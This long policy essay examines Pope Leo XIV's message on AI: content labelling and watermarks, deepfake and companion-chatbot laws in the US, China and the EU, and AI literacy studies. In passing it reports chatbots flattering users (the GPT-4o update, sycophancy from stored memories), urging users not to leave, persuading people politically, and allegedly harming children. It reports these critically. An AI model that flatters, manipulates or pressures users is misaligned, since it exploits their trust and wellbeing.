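Leo asks media companies to make sure that AI-made or AI-altered content is "clearly marked". The three main ways to mark it each fail at a different point.

A visible label is a caption or symbol that anyone can read. It works as long as it stays with the content and people notice it. Full Fact found that the Traoré video was labelled "a work of fiction" low in its original YouTube description. A Facebook page then shared the video as genuine, without the label.

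A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds to the image or sound, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software. It can survive some cropping and compression, but heavy editing can destroy it. Spanish fact-checkers at Newtral exposed the hospital pictures of Leo by finding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, according to Crónica Central's *Son falsas las primeras imágenes del papa León XIV difundidas como reales* (2026). A watermark only helps if the generator adds one, though, and people can run openly available models without it.

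Signed provenance records document where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of what it did and a digital signature that depends on the exact contents of the file. If someone changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. Several Sony and Leica cameras write such records automatically, according to PhotographyTalk's *Pope Leo XIV Calls AI Images a ‘Powerful Amplifier’ of Disinformation*. The record disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips the attached data. It also cannot prove that a scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen.

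All three leave open what to make of content with no mark. Suppose 1,000 pictures of an event circulate, 100 of them fake, and software finds a watermark in 50 of the fakes. Of the 950 remaining pictures, 50 are fake, or about 5%, compared with 10% before. Marking has helped, but someone who now assumes that unmarked pictures are real will believe those 50 more readily than before. Programs that look for traces of AI other than watermarks cannot be relied on to catch them, because current tools are not accurate enough, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*.

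### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to Leo's demand. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required organisations to disclose that the deepfakes they publish are artificial. Companies that provide generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The duty to disclose does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it does not cover many of the students who make deepfakes of their classmates.

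American federal law concentrates on sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect four months after Grok altered pictures of women. It might not have helped many of them anyway, because the law defines intimate images by nudity or sexual acts, which excludes pictures of women in bikinis.

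In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader right over one's own likeness within copyright law. Its bill would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their face, voice or body shared without their consent, even if the imitations were labelled or were not sexual. Of these approaches, this is the closest to Leo's view that a face belongs to one unrepeatable person, though it doesn't depend on his theology.

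### The midterm advertisements

Campaigns had little reason to disclose their use of AI in the American elections of November 2026. They and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, Nieman Lab reported that month in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. By 11 October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

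That 70% does not measure deception, because some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, and a voter loses little by not knowing that a wheat field is artificial. At the other extreme was a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. The researchers could also count only the videos they recognised as AI-made, and they were most likely to miss good fakes without labels. Rules that treat the wheat field and the monologue alike would produce so many labels that voters might stop reading them.

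### Satire, consent and restored voices

Satirists have always used the faces of powerful people, and a strict consent rule would let politicians block jokes about themselves. An AI picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat went viral in 2023, and it is unclear whether it harmed anyone. The AI Act lets makers of obviously satirical or artistic work disclose their use of AI without spoiling the work, and the Danish bill makes an exception for parody and satire. Leo does not mention satire. But people will abuse any exception, since the maker of the Traoré video also called it fiction. A sensible test is whether an ordinary viewer would see the joke if the video were shared without its caption.

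A stronger reason not to treat copying itself as wrong is that it can help people who have lost their voices. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had badly affected her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI copy of her voice, made from recordings of her old speeches. Fraudsters can use the same technology to imitate a stranger from a short clip, and because it needs so little audio, it can also restore the voice of a patient who has only a few old recordings.

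The label "AI-generated voice" would accurately describe both Wexton's speech and the Traoré video, but it would not show that only Wexton chose her own words. Media companies that want to follow Leo's advice could also state whether the person shown approved the words.

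## What the message asks of companies and lawmakers

Leo XIV objects to the "oligopolistic control" of AI by a handful of companies. An oligopoly is a market that a few sellers dominate.

### How few companies control AI

Within the industry, the charge fits chips best. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, including those of Nvidia's rival AMD. Developers of leading models therefore have very little choice of supplier.

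A few apps also have most of the users. In March 2026 ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in China and Alibaba's Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. The flattering GPT-4o update is good evidence for Leo's argument, since one company changed the tone of a large share of the world's chatbot conversations and most users didn't know why.

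The models themselves are harder to control. Several companies compete to make the best one, and others, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. People who download the weights can run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer can't take it back. Stanford University researchers calculated in their AI Index for 2025 that the price of running a model about as capable as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold in two years. A drop that large suggests that companies were still competing.

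More competition would not necessarily make chatbots less affectionate. If users prefer warmer chatbots, competing companies have more reason to make theirs warm than a monopolist does. Leo's worries about power and attachment may therefore need different remedies.

### TIME's "Architects of AI"

Leo identifies the companies by their founders, who he says were presented as the creators of the "Person of the Year 2025". *TIME* magazine deliberately gave that title to people, the "individuals who imagined, designed, and built AI", as Fortune (2025) reported, although it had honoured the personal computer in 1982. Leo's wording sounds as if the 2025 title went to AI itself.

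One of the two covers shows eight industry leaders sitting on a steel beam, according to Arquitectura Viva's *TIME magazine names AI architects its Person of the Year* (2025). They are Mark Zuckerberg, Lisa Su, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Fei-Fei Li. Most of them founded or co-founded the companies they are known for. Su did not. She became chief executive of AMD in 2014, and the company dates from 1969, yet TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year* includes her as one of its three examples. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, but Google has owned it since 2014. CBS News' *Time's 2025 Person of the Year goes to "the architects of AI"* describes the winners as "minds and financiers", a wider group than founders.

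The cover does not reliably show who holds the power. Li is mainly a scientist, and the heads of Microsoft and Amazon are not on it, although those companies rent out much of the computing power that AI runs on.

### The remark about rewriting history

Leo also writes, without giving an example, that AI systems are capable of "even rewriting human history — including the history of the Church", often without people realising it.

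The closest public statement came from Musk, one of the men on the *TIME* cover. In June 2025 he wrote that his company would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. Some of those errors would no doubt be real, but whoever decides what counts as an error in, say, the history of the Crusades has great influence over people who learn that history from a chatbot. On a smaller scale, the fake speech praising Ibrahim Traoré, which used real footage of Leo, has already put a false event into the record of his papacy.

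Governments can do this too, which Leo leaves out by focusing on companies. China's rules on companion chatbots forbid promoting "historical nihilism" or conducting illegal religious activities, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). "Historical nihilism" is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. A Chinese chatbot that gave a frank history of the country's underground Catholics could break both rules.

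### What each group should do

Responsibility is the first pillar of Leo's proposed alliance between people and AI, and he gives each group its own task.

| Group | What Leo asks | An existing law or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of platforms | Weigh the common good as well as profit | The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risks they pose to society and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling |
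| AI developers | Be open about design principles and moderation, so that users can give informed consent | OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave |
| Legislators and regulators | Protect human dignity, prevent emotional attachment to chatbots, and curb false or manipulative content | Companion chatbot laws, and the rules on deepfakes and labels |
| Media companies | Put truth before attention, mark AI-made content, and protect authors' work | The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism (2023) commits its supporters to separating authentic from synthetic material |

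Leo wants heads of platforms to care for the public as they care for "the well-being of their own children". It is good to ask executives whether they do, but this is a weak rule for an industry, because a company that makes its feed or chatbot less absorbing may lose users to one that doesn't. Appeals to conscience work better when a law also binds competitors. Some lawmakers have passed such laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that bars social media platforms from using addictive features on under-16s.

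The developers' published descriptions only partly meet Leo's request because they usually leave out the reward signals and user trials.

Leo calls on all sectors to cooperate and lists the technology industry first. Lawmakers need engineers to tell them what a rule would do in practice. But McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Leo's call for cooperation does not address this conflict of interest. Lawmakers could reduce it by publishing who proposed each exemption.

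### Authors and journalists

Leo asks for protection of the "authorship and sovereign ownership" of the work of journalists and other creators. Taken literally, this would give them more than the law does. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models, without asking the authors, on books it had bought, but that it had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The authors were paid because the company had pirated their books, even though they lost on training. Other American cases may turn out differently.

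In the EU, copyright holders can reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, and since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training material. These rules are closer to Leo's idea of ownership, though authors have to act first and may not be able to tell whether a developer complied. Large publishers can also sell licences to AI companies. Local newspapers, whose reporting matters most for the news problems Leo describes, have much less bargaining power.

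### Whether a law can prevent attachment

Leo's most unusual request is one sentence to lawmakers, saying that appropriate regulation "can protect individuals from forming emotional attachments to chatbots". He does not explain what kind of regulation he means, and a law cannot forbid people from feeling attached. Lawmakers have so far used four methods.

Disclosure rules require companies to tell users that they are talking to software. Crisis protocols require a response when someone mentions suicide, usually a helpline number. Age limits keep children away from some services or features, which prevents attachment among those they exclude. Design rules forbid chatbot behaviour that creates attachment, such as declaring love or making users feel guilty for leaving. Someone can be deeply attached to a chatbot despite knowing that it is software and having a helpline number, so only design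 rules deal with attachment among people who keep using the product.

| Law | Applies from | Main methods | Design rules against attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Disclosure, crisis protocol | None |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis protocol, break reminders for known minors | None |
| China's Interim Measures | July 2026 | All four | For all ages |
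| New York's second companion law | January 2027 | Age checks, design rules | For minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks, design rules, crisis protocol, audits | For children |
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (bans), August 2026 (disclosure) | Disclosure, ban on harmful manipulation | Only where significant harm is likely |

Leo refers to "individuals" and sets no age limit. By that standard, China's rules come closest to his wording, which is awkward because he also worries about hidden control of thought.

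### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It requires a company to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol to prevent suicidal content. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

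An earlier version of SB 243 would also have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Both provisions were removed before the bill passed, including the ban, which was the provision closest to Leo's concern.

Lawmakers returned to the subject within a year. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, a name that evidently refers to Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents blame ChatGPT and are suing OpenAI. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

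- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going

By default, the chatbot must also forget earlier conversations, send no push notifications and stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

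A company can avoid most of this by excluding children. Otherwise, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, it must either find out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They also expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, since it applies to systems based on what they can do, not how companies advertise them.

Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. For six months, neither law will require a companion chatbot to remind a child to take a break.

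### New York's two laws

New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It requires companion services to have protocols for suicidal users and to remind users they are not talking to a human. The attorney general enforces the law, and penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

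The second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It bars companies from offering minors twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the child, make emotional appeals, present personal opinions, flatter, or ask unsolicited questions about feelings. It also may not use personal information the child gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

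This law covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow tools such as customer service bots. Companies have to treat every user as a minor until an age check shows otherwise. Adam's Law forbids only disproportionate flattery, while New York forbids all flattery. New York's law is therefore more likely to apply to the moderately friendly chatbots that people in the British experiment became most attached to.

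Ten other states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and most of these laws take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve states require disclosure and crisis protocols. Most also require "reasonable measures" against manipulation or emotional dependency, but only for minors. Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

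### China's rules for every age

China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or damage users' real relationships, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). These prohibitions cover much the same harms that Leo fears. The Measures still allow artificial companionship and encourage companies to develop it for older people.

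Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Companies must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let users leave without trying to keep them talking. The last rule would outlaw the "before you go" messages that De Freitas and colleagues found on American apps.

Before a product reaches the public, its provider must assess its safety and file a report, and app stores must check the filing before they list the app. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is tiny for a large company, but the authorities can also suspend the service. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rules are meant to reduce it.

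The largest companies responded bluntly, with Doubao and Qwen shutting down the personas users had created, some modelled on dead relatives, after ten days' notice. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, but some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, where users in minor mode can talk to only four personas: three teachers and a homework helper. But children can still register with an adult's identity number, and smaller apps kept running.

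### Europe and the American federal government

The EU has no law specifically on companion chatbots. Its AI Act forbids systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that talked a lonely pensioner out of her savings could well break this rule, though one she merely became fond of probably would not. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. European regulators can also use privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million, partly because the company had no effective way of checking users' ages.

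In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The FTC issued the orders to gather information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Just Security wrote that nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. States have moved faster, and Levy reports that eight sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

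Congress is considering several proposals. The House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills, some of which deal with chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. The sponsor of another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, refers to "unhealthy emotional dependence" in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would ban companion chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).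 These last two bills are both about minors, so they would not help adults who are attached to chatbots.

### Adult freedom and lonely users

An adult who wants an AI boyfriend can reasonably object that this is nobody else's business. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks the American laws reflect this view. In the Chinese-language article *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin writes that these laws leave the form and limits of the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats the relationship itself as something to regulate.

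The evidence favours a position between the two. Four weeks with a friendly chatbot made British adults more attached but had no measurable effect on their wellbeing, which is a weak reason to stop adults from having companions. However, people who stayed to answer a chatbot that urged them not to leave did not enjoy the conversation more, so banning such messages takes away nothing they wanted. Respect for autonomy therefore rules out a general ban on attachment but permits rules against tricks that bypass people's choices.

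Lonely people have the most to lose from limits on chatbots, since a chatbot can bring them some relief when they have nobody else. Under New York's second law, a chatbot may answer a girl who writes that she is sad, but it may not be the first to ask how she feels. A defender of the law could reply that she needs an adult who can do something about it, which is true if she has such an adult. Adam's Law handles this better because it expressly allows information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

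China's experience suggests a more modest step: a regulator could require months of notice and a way to save the conversations. Even someone who thinks that people should not love software can see that it is cruel to give a widow ten days to say goodbye to a copy of her husband.

### Free speech and vague rules

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's second law raises First Amendment concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring tools. For example, if a 17-year-old asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the ban on personal opinions would presumably let the chatbot answer that the second is clearer, but perhaps not that it likes the second more. A court would have to decide whether the state may forbid the chatbot from stating that preference.

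American courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. Early in the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat them as protected, and a settlement ended the case before a higher court could rule.

Vagueness is a more practical problem. Brinsa cites two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. If a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", this could be encouragement or illegal flattery. And if a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the ban on using old personal information may prevent the chatbot from warning them. The evidence for that ban is also mixed, because stored information made models more sycophantic but did not measurably make people like a chatbot more. An exception for safety, which Adam's Law already has, would remove the worst cases.

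### The privacy cost of age checks

To give children special protection, a company must find out which users are children, which means checking adults too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts age verification among the ineffective methods lawmakers have copied from social media rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and narrower safeguards.

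The new laws are meant to limit how much age checks intrude on privacy. In California, a phone's operating system will send the app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, without requiring an identity document. For web browsers, the proposed rules allow companies to estimate age from a face, check an ID, or use cryptography that confirms only whether the person is a minor. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data afterwards.

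Age checks will still make errors. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its age check is wrong 5% of the time for both groups. It would give 5,000 minors the adult version and 45,000 adults the child's version, and many of those adults would then have to show an ID to correct the mistake. Linking an identity to companion chatbot conversations is riskier than showing an ID to buy alcohol, because people confide in these chatbots about illness, sex and debts.

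### Whether the laws work

Nobody yet knows whether New York's chatbot laws work. The Business Council of New York State argued against the second law because the first had been in force for less than six months, which is a fair point about evidence. Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, answered that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. Lawmakers often have to act before they have enough evidence, but they can write laws that help produce it.

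The California laws measure attachment poorly. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in distress, that there were more users, or that the software had become better at detecting distress. The first audits under Adam's Law are due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditors will check whether companies followed the rules, not whether children became less dependent on chatbots.

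Disclosure will probably do little, because people in the British experiment who grew attached to chatbots knew they were talking to software. Design rules look more promising, since changing the chatbot's manner in the same experiment was enough to change how attached people became. Time limits have a discouraging precedent. David Zendle and colleagues studied China's 2019 limits on how long minors could play video games and found no credible evidence that heavy play had declined, though their data did not separate minors from adults.

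The Chinese shutdown could test Leo's sentence better than any of these laws has so far. Millions of people lost a companion on the same day, while users of smaller apps kept theirs. Researchers could survey both groups over the following year to find out whether those who lost a companion saw more of other people, moved to another app, or were simply lonelier.

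## Teaching people to understand AI

Most laws on companion chatbots protect only children, so adults have to rely largely on their own judgement. Leo XIV wants to improve that judgement through education, the third pillar of the alliance he proposes between people and AI.

### What Leo wants people to learn

Leo wants this teaching in schools at every level, and also for older adults and marginalised people, who he says often feel "excluded and powerless" when technology changes quickly. His list of subjects is long:

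- how algorithms choose what appears in a feed
- how AI biases work
- how the AI economy makes money, and how that might change
- how to check sources, and who may have an interest in selecting them
- how to use privacy settings and make complaints
- how to protect one's photographs, face and voice from misuse
- how to treat AI systems as tools despite their human manner

People can learn from a book how a feed ranks posts, but checking sources is a habit that takes practice. Treating a chatbot as a tool depends partly on feelings, which lessons may not change.

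Leo wants people "always" to check the sources an AI system gives them. Hardly anyone could do this. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would need an hour to check the answers at three minutes each. A more realistic rule is to check when a mistake would have serious consequences and chatbots often get the subject wrong, as with voting deadlines.

### The comparison with the industrial revolution

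Leo compares digital literacy to the basic literacy people needed in the industrial revolution. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew a similar parallel in their 2025 draft on AI literacy. They wrote that "the definition of literacy has changed over the centuries", according to TeachNet's *A New AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education*.

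England had cotton mills for about a century before Parliament set up a national system of elementary schools in 1870. Many mill workers could not read, so factories could evidently run without literate workers. The workers needed literacy more than their employers did, for instance to read a contract or a newspaper. This fits Leo's statement that literacy enabled people "to respond to new developments".

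The ability to read also stays useful longer than most advice about AI. Advice to look for a blurred mouth in a deepfake, for example, may be useless within a year. Lessons on why people make fakes and how to trace a video to its source will probably stay useful longer. Schools can't teach media and AI literacy in place of reading. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) says that pupils cannot think critically about media and AI unless they read fluently and have a solid grounding in science, mathematics and the humanities. Leo makes a similar point when he asks, in a parenthesis, for "humanistic and cultural education" as well.

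### School frameworks and the PISA test

Leo acknowledges that "some civil institutions" already promote this kind of teaching. He doesn't name any, but he probably had the OECD in mind. In September 2025 the Vatican's communication department called for "Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL)", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Release of the Dicastery for Communication* (2025). The OECD is preparing a test with the same name and abbreviation.

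The European Commission and the OECD published the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. It lists 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it, according to the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. Rowe (2026) writes in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that pupils should learn that AI systems are not human and cannot replace human care or relationships, and should learn when not to use AI. Some activities need no computer, which matters for poorer schools.

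PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will test media and AI literacy in 2029. Pupils will work in simulated social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. In their draft plan for the test, Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recommend spending half the test time on judging and creating content. Their sample questions for pupils include "Why am I seeing this message" and who, including AI companies, benefits from it. They also mention "friendship chatbots" and the power of "a handful of dominant platforms", so their concerns overlap heavily with Leo's.

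A simulation can show whether pupils trace a claim to its source, but it is much less suited to finding out whether they confide in a chatbot late at night. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues add that many schools lack devices and many teachers feel unprepared.

### The Vatican conference and Leo's address

On 21 May 2026 the Vatican held a conference on the message at the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome. De Carvalho reported for Vatican News that academics, technology experts and journalists took part. Participants warned of deepfakes, bias and digital exclusion but welcomed the responsible use of AI, according to National Record's *An African Perspective on AI*. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, who heads the Vatican's department for culture and education, spoke of the "painful consequences" deepfakes may have for relationships, according to LifeSiteNews' *Vatican cardinal warns of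 ‘painful consequences’ from AI ‘deepfakes’* (2026).

In Nigeria, the Diocese of Oyo marked the World Day with the phrase "Media Education as an antidote", which appears in Nhịp Cầu Tâm Giao's *Nigeria* (2026). This slogan falls far short of a course in media education, but the Church could teach one in its more than 200,000 schools worldwide, a scale few other organisations can match.

On 22 May Leo XIV told the conference's participants that digital literacy lessons must also teach "the truth about God and about humanity". He said that parents and teachers should guide young people in learning to use technology in moderation, and that the Church should help technologies contribute to "the salvation of those who use them".

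This changes what he is asking for, because any state school could teach the January list, but many could not teach the truth about God as Leo understands it. A pupil who checked every source but believed none of the theology might do very well in PISA and still lack what Leo considers most important. He may have meant only Catholic education, since he was addressing a Catholic conference, but he did not limit the sentence to it.

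A secular teacher can still take something from the message. A lesson on companion chatbots needs some idea of what friendship is for. Explaining how an LLM works won't provide that, but novels and philosophy might.

### A warning about persuasion

The best evidence for Leo's remedy appeared eight months after his message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an LLM that was trying to change their views. Some first read a few sentences warning that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. On average, the warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%.

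Lin and colleagues warned everyone in their election experiments, so they could not measure how much the warning helped. Orchinik and Rand could, because their comparison group read no warning. In their second experiment, they also told some people which side the AI would take, but this made no clear difference.

"About half" is a rough figure, however. People who read no warning moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and Orchinik and Rand found that the warning's average effect was only about 2 points, which looks more like a quarter. The two results differ because the AI changed views much more on some topics than on others, so averaging percentages gives a different answer from calculating a percentage from the averages.

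Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the warning would still work a week later. They also did not test whether it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. Someone who discounts everything a chatbot writes will ignore its true claims along with its false ones. The warning did not measurably reduce people's general trust in generative AI, which is somewhat reassuring.

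### Whether lessons reduce reliance on wrong answers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave randomly chosen high-school pupils a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. All the pupils then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Pupils adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make pupils more likely to reject correct suggestions, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial. Orchinik and Rand's experiments could not rule out this drawback.

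Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed faulty AI answers and practised improving their questions to an LLM. Two days later, they and a group of pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with an LLM. Each problem came with a suggested question for the LLM, and half of these questions left out important information.

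| Result | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large, at 0.8 standard deviations, but it led to only about one more point out of 20. Workshop attendance depended on class timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

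The two trials also tested different skills. A pupil can notice that a question leaves something out by comparing it with the exercise. But a pupil needs to be able to do the mathematics to notice that ChatGPT has solved a puzzle wrongly, and a text about LLMs doesn't teach mathematics. Even experts can miss errors. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones. All the physicians had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but 20 hours did not fully protect them.

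Course organisers could easily mistake confidence for skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants in a role-play about how developers train LLMs rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in the other group. But when Clerc and colleagues asked pupils about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable, their responses had practically no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that AI-literate users overestimated their performance with ChatGPT even more than novices did. Schools that want to know whether their lessons work should watch what pupils do with a chatbot.

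### How long the effects last

A single lesson rarely has a lasting effect. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that gains in literacy fade without reinforcement. Showing people common manipulation tricks in advance, which psychologists call inoculation, can protect them for some weeks. An hour of media training in India produced no measurable improvement.

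A longer course in the same country did much better. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested it in a trial with more than 13,500 adolescents in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Pupils on the course attended four 90-minute sessions in public libraries over about 14 weeks (The Wire, *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*). They became noticeably better at telling true health information from false, and the improvement held four months later, according to American University (2025). PoliSciData reports that the improvement extended to political misinformation, which the course had not covered, and that the pupils' parents improved too.

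This is encouraging for Leo, who wants to reach poor communities as well as schools. It suggests that six hours spread over a term can achieve what one hour cannot, though the two Indian trials also differed in subject and participants' age. The course dealt with health rumours, and nobody knows whether it would help a teenager talking to a chatbot.

Schoenberger points out in an article on the Bihar trial that adults who have left school are harder to reach. Pupils have to come to class, but a retired man who believes an AI-made video of the pope has no reason to sign up for a course on deepfakes. If the parents in Bihar learned from their children, parishes and families may reach older people better than formal classes.

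### Knowing that a chatbot is a machine

Leo expects literacy to help people resist "the anthropomorphizing tendencies of AI systems". Education can probably help if he means that people will stop believing a chatbot is a person, but the evidence is against him if he means that they will stop becoming attached to it.

Most people who love a chatbot know that it is a machine. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most of the Replika users interviewed felt bonds with the chatbot at least as strong as those with people, but would not grant it genuine human status. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot cannot care about you and still feeling close to it. It also describes a study of users of the companion app Soulmate, most of whom described the app's closure as a death. Some tried to recreate their companions on other platforms.

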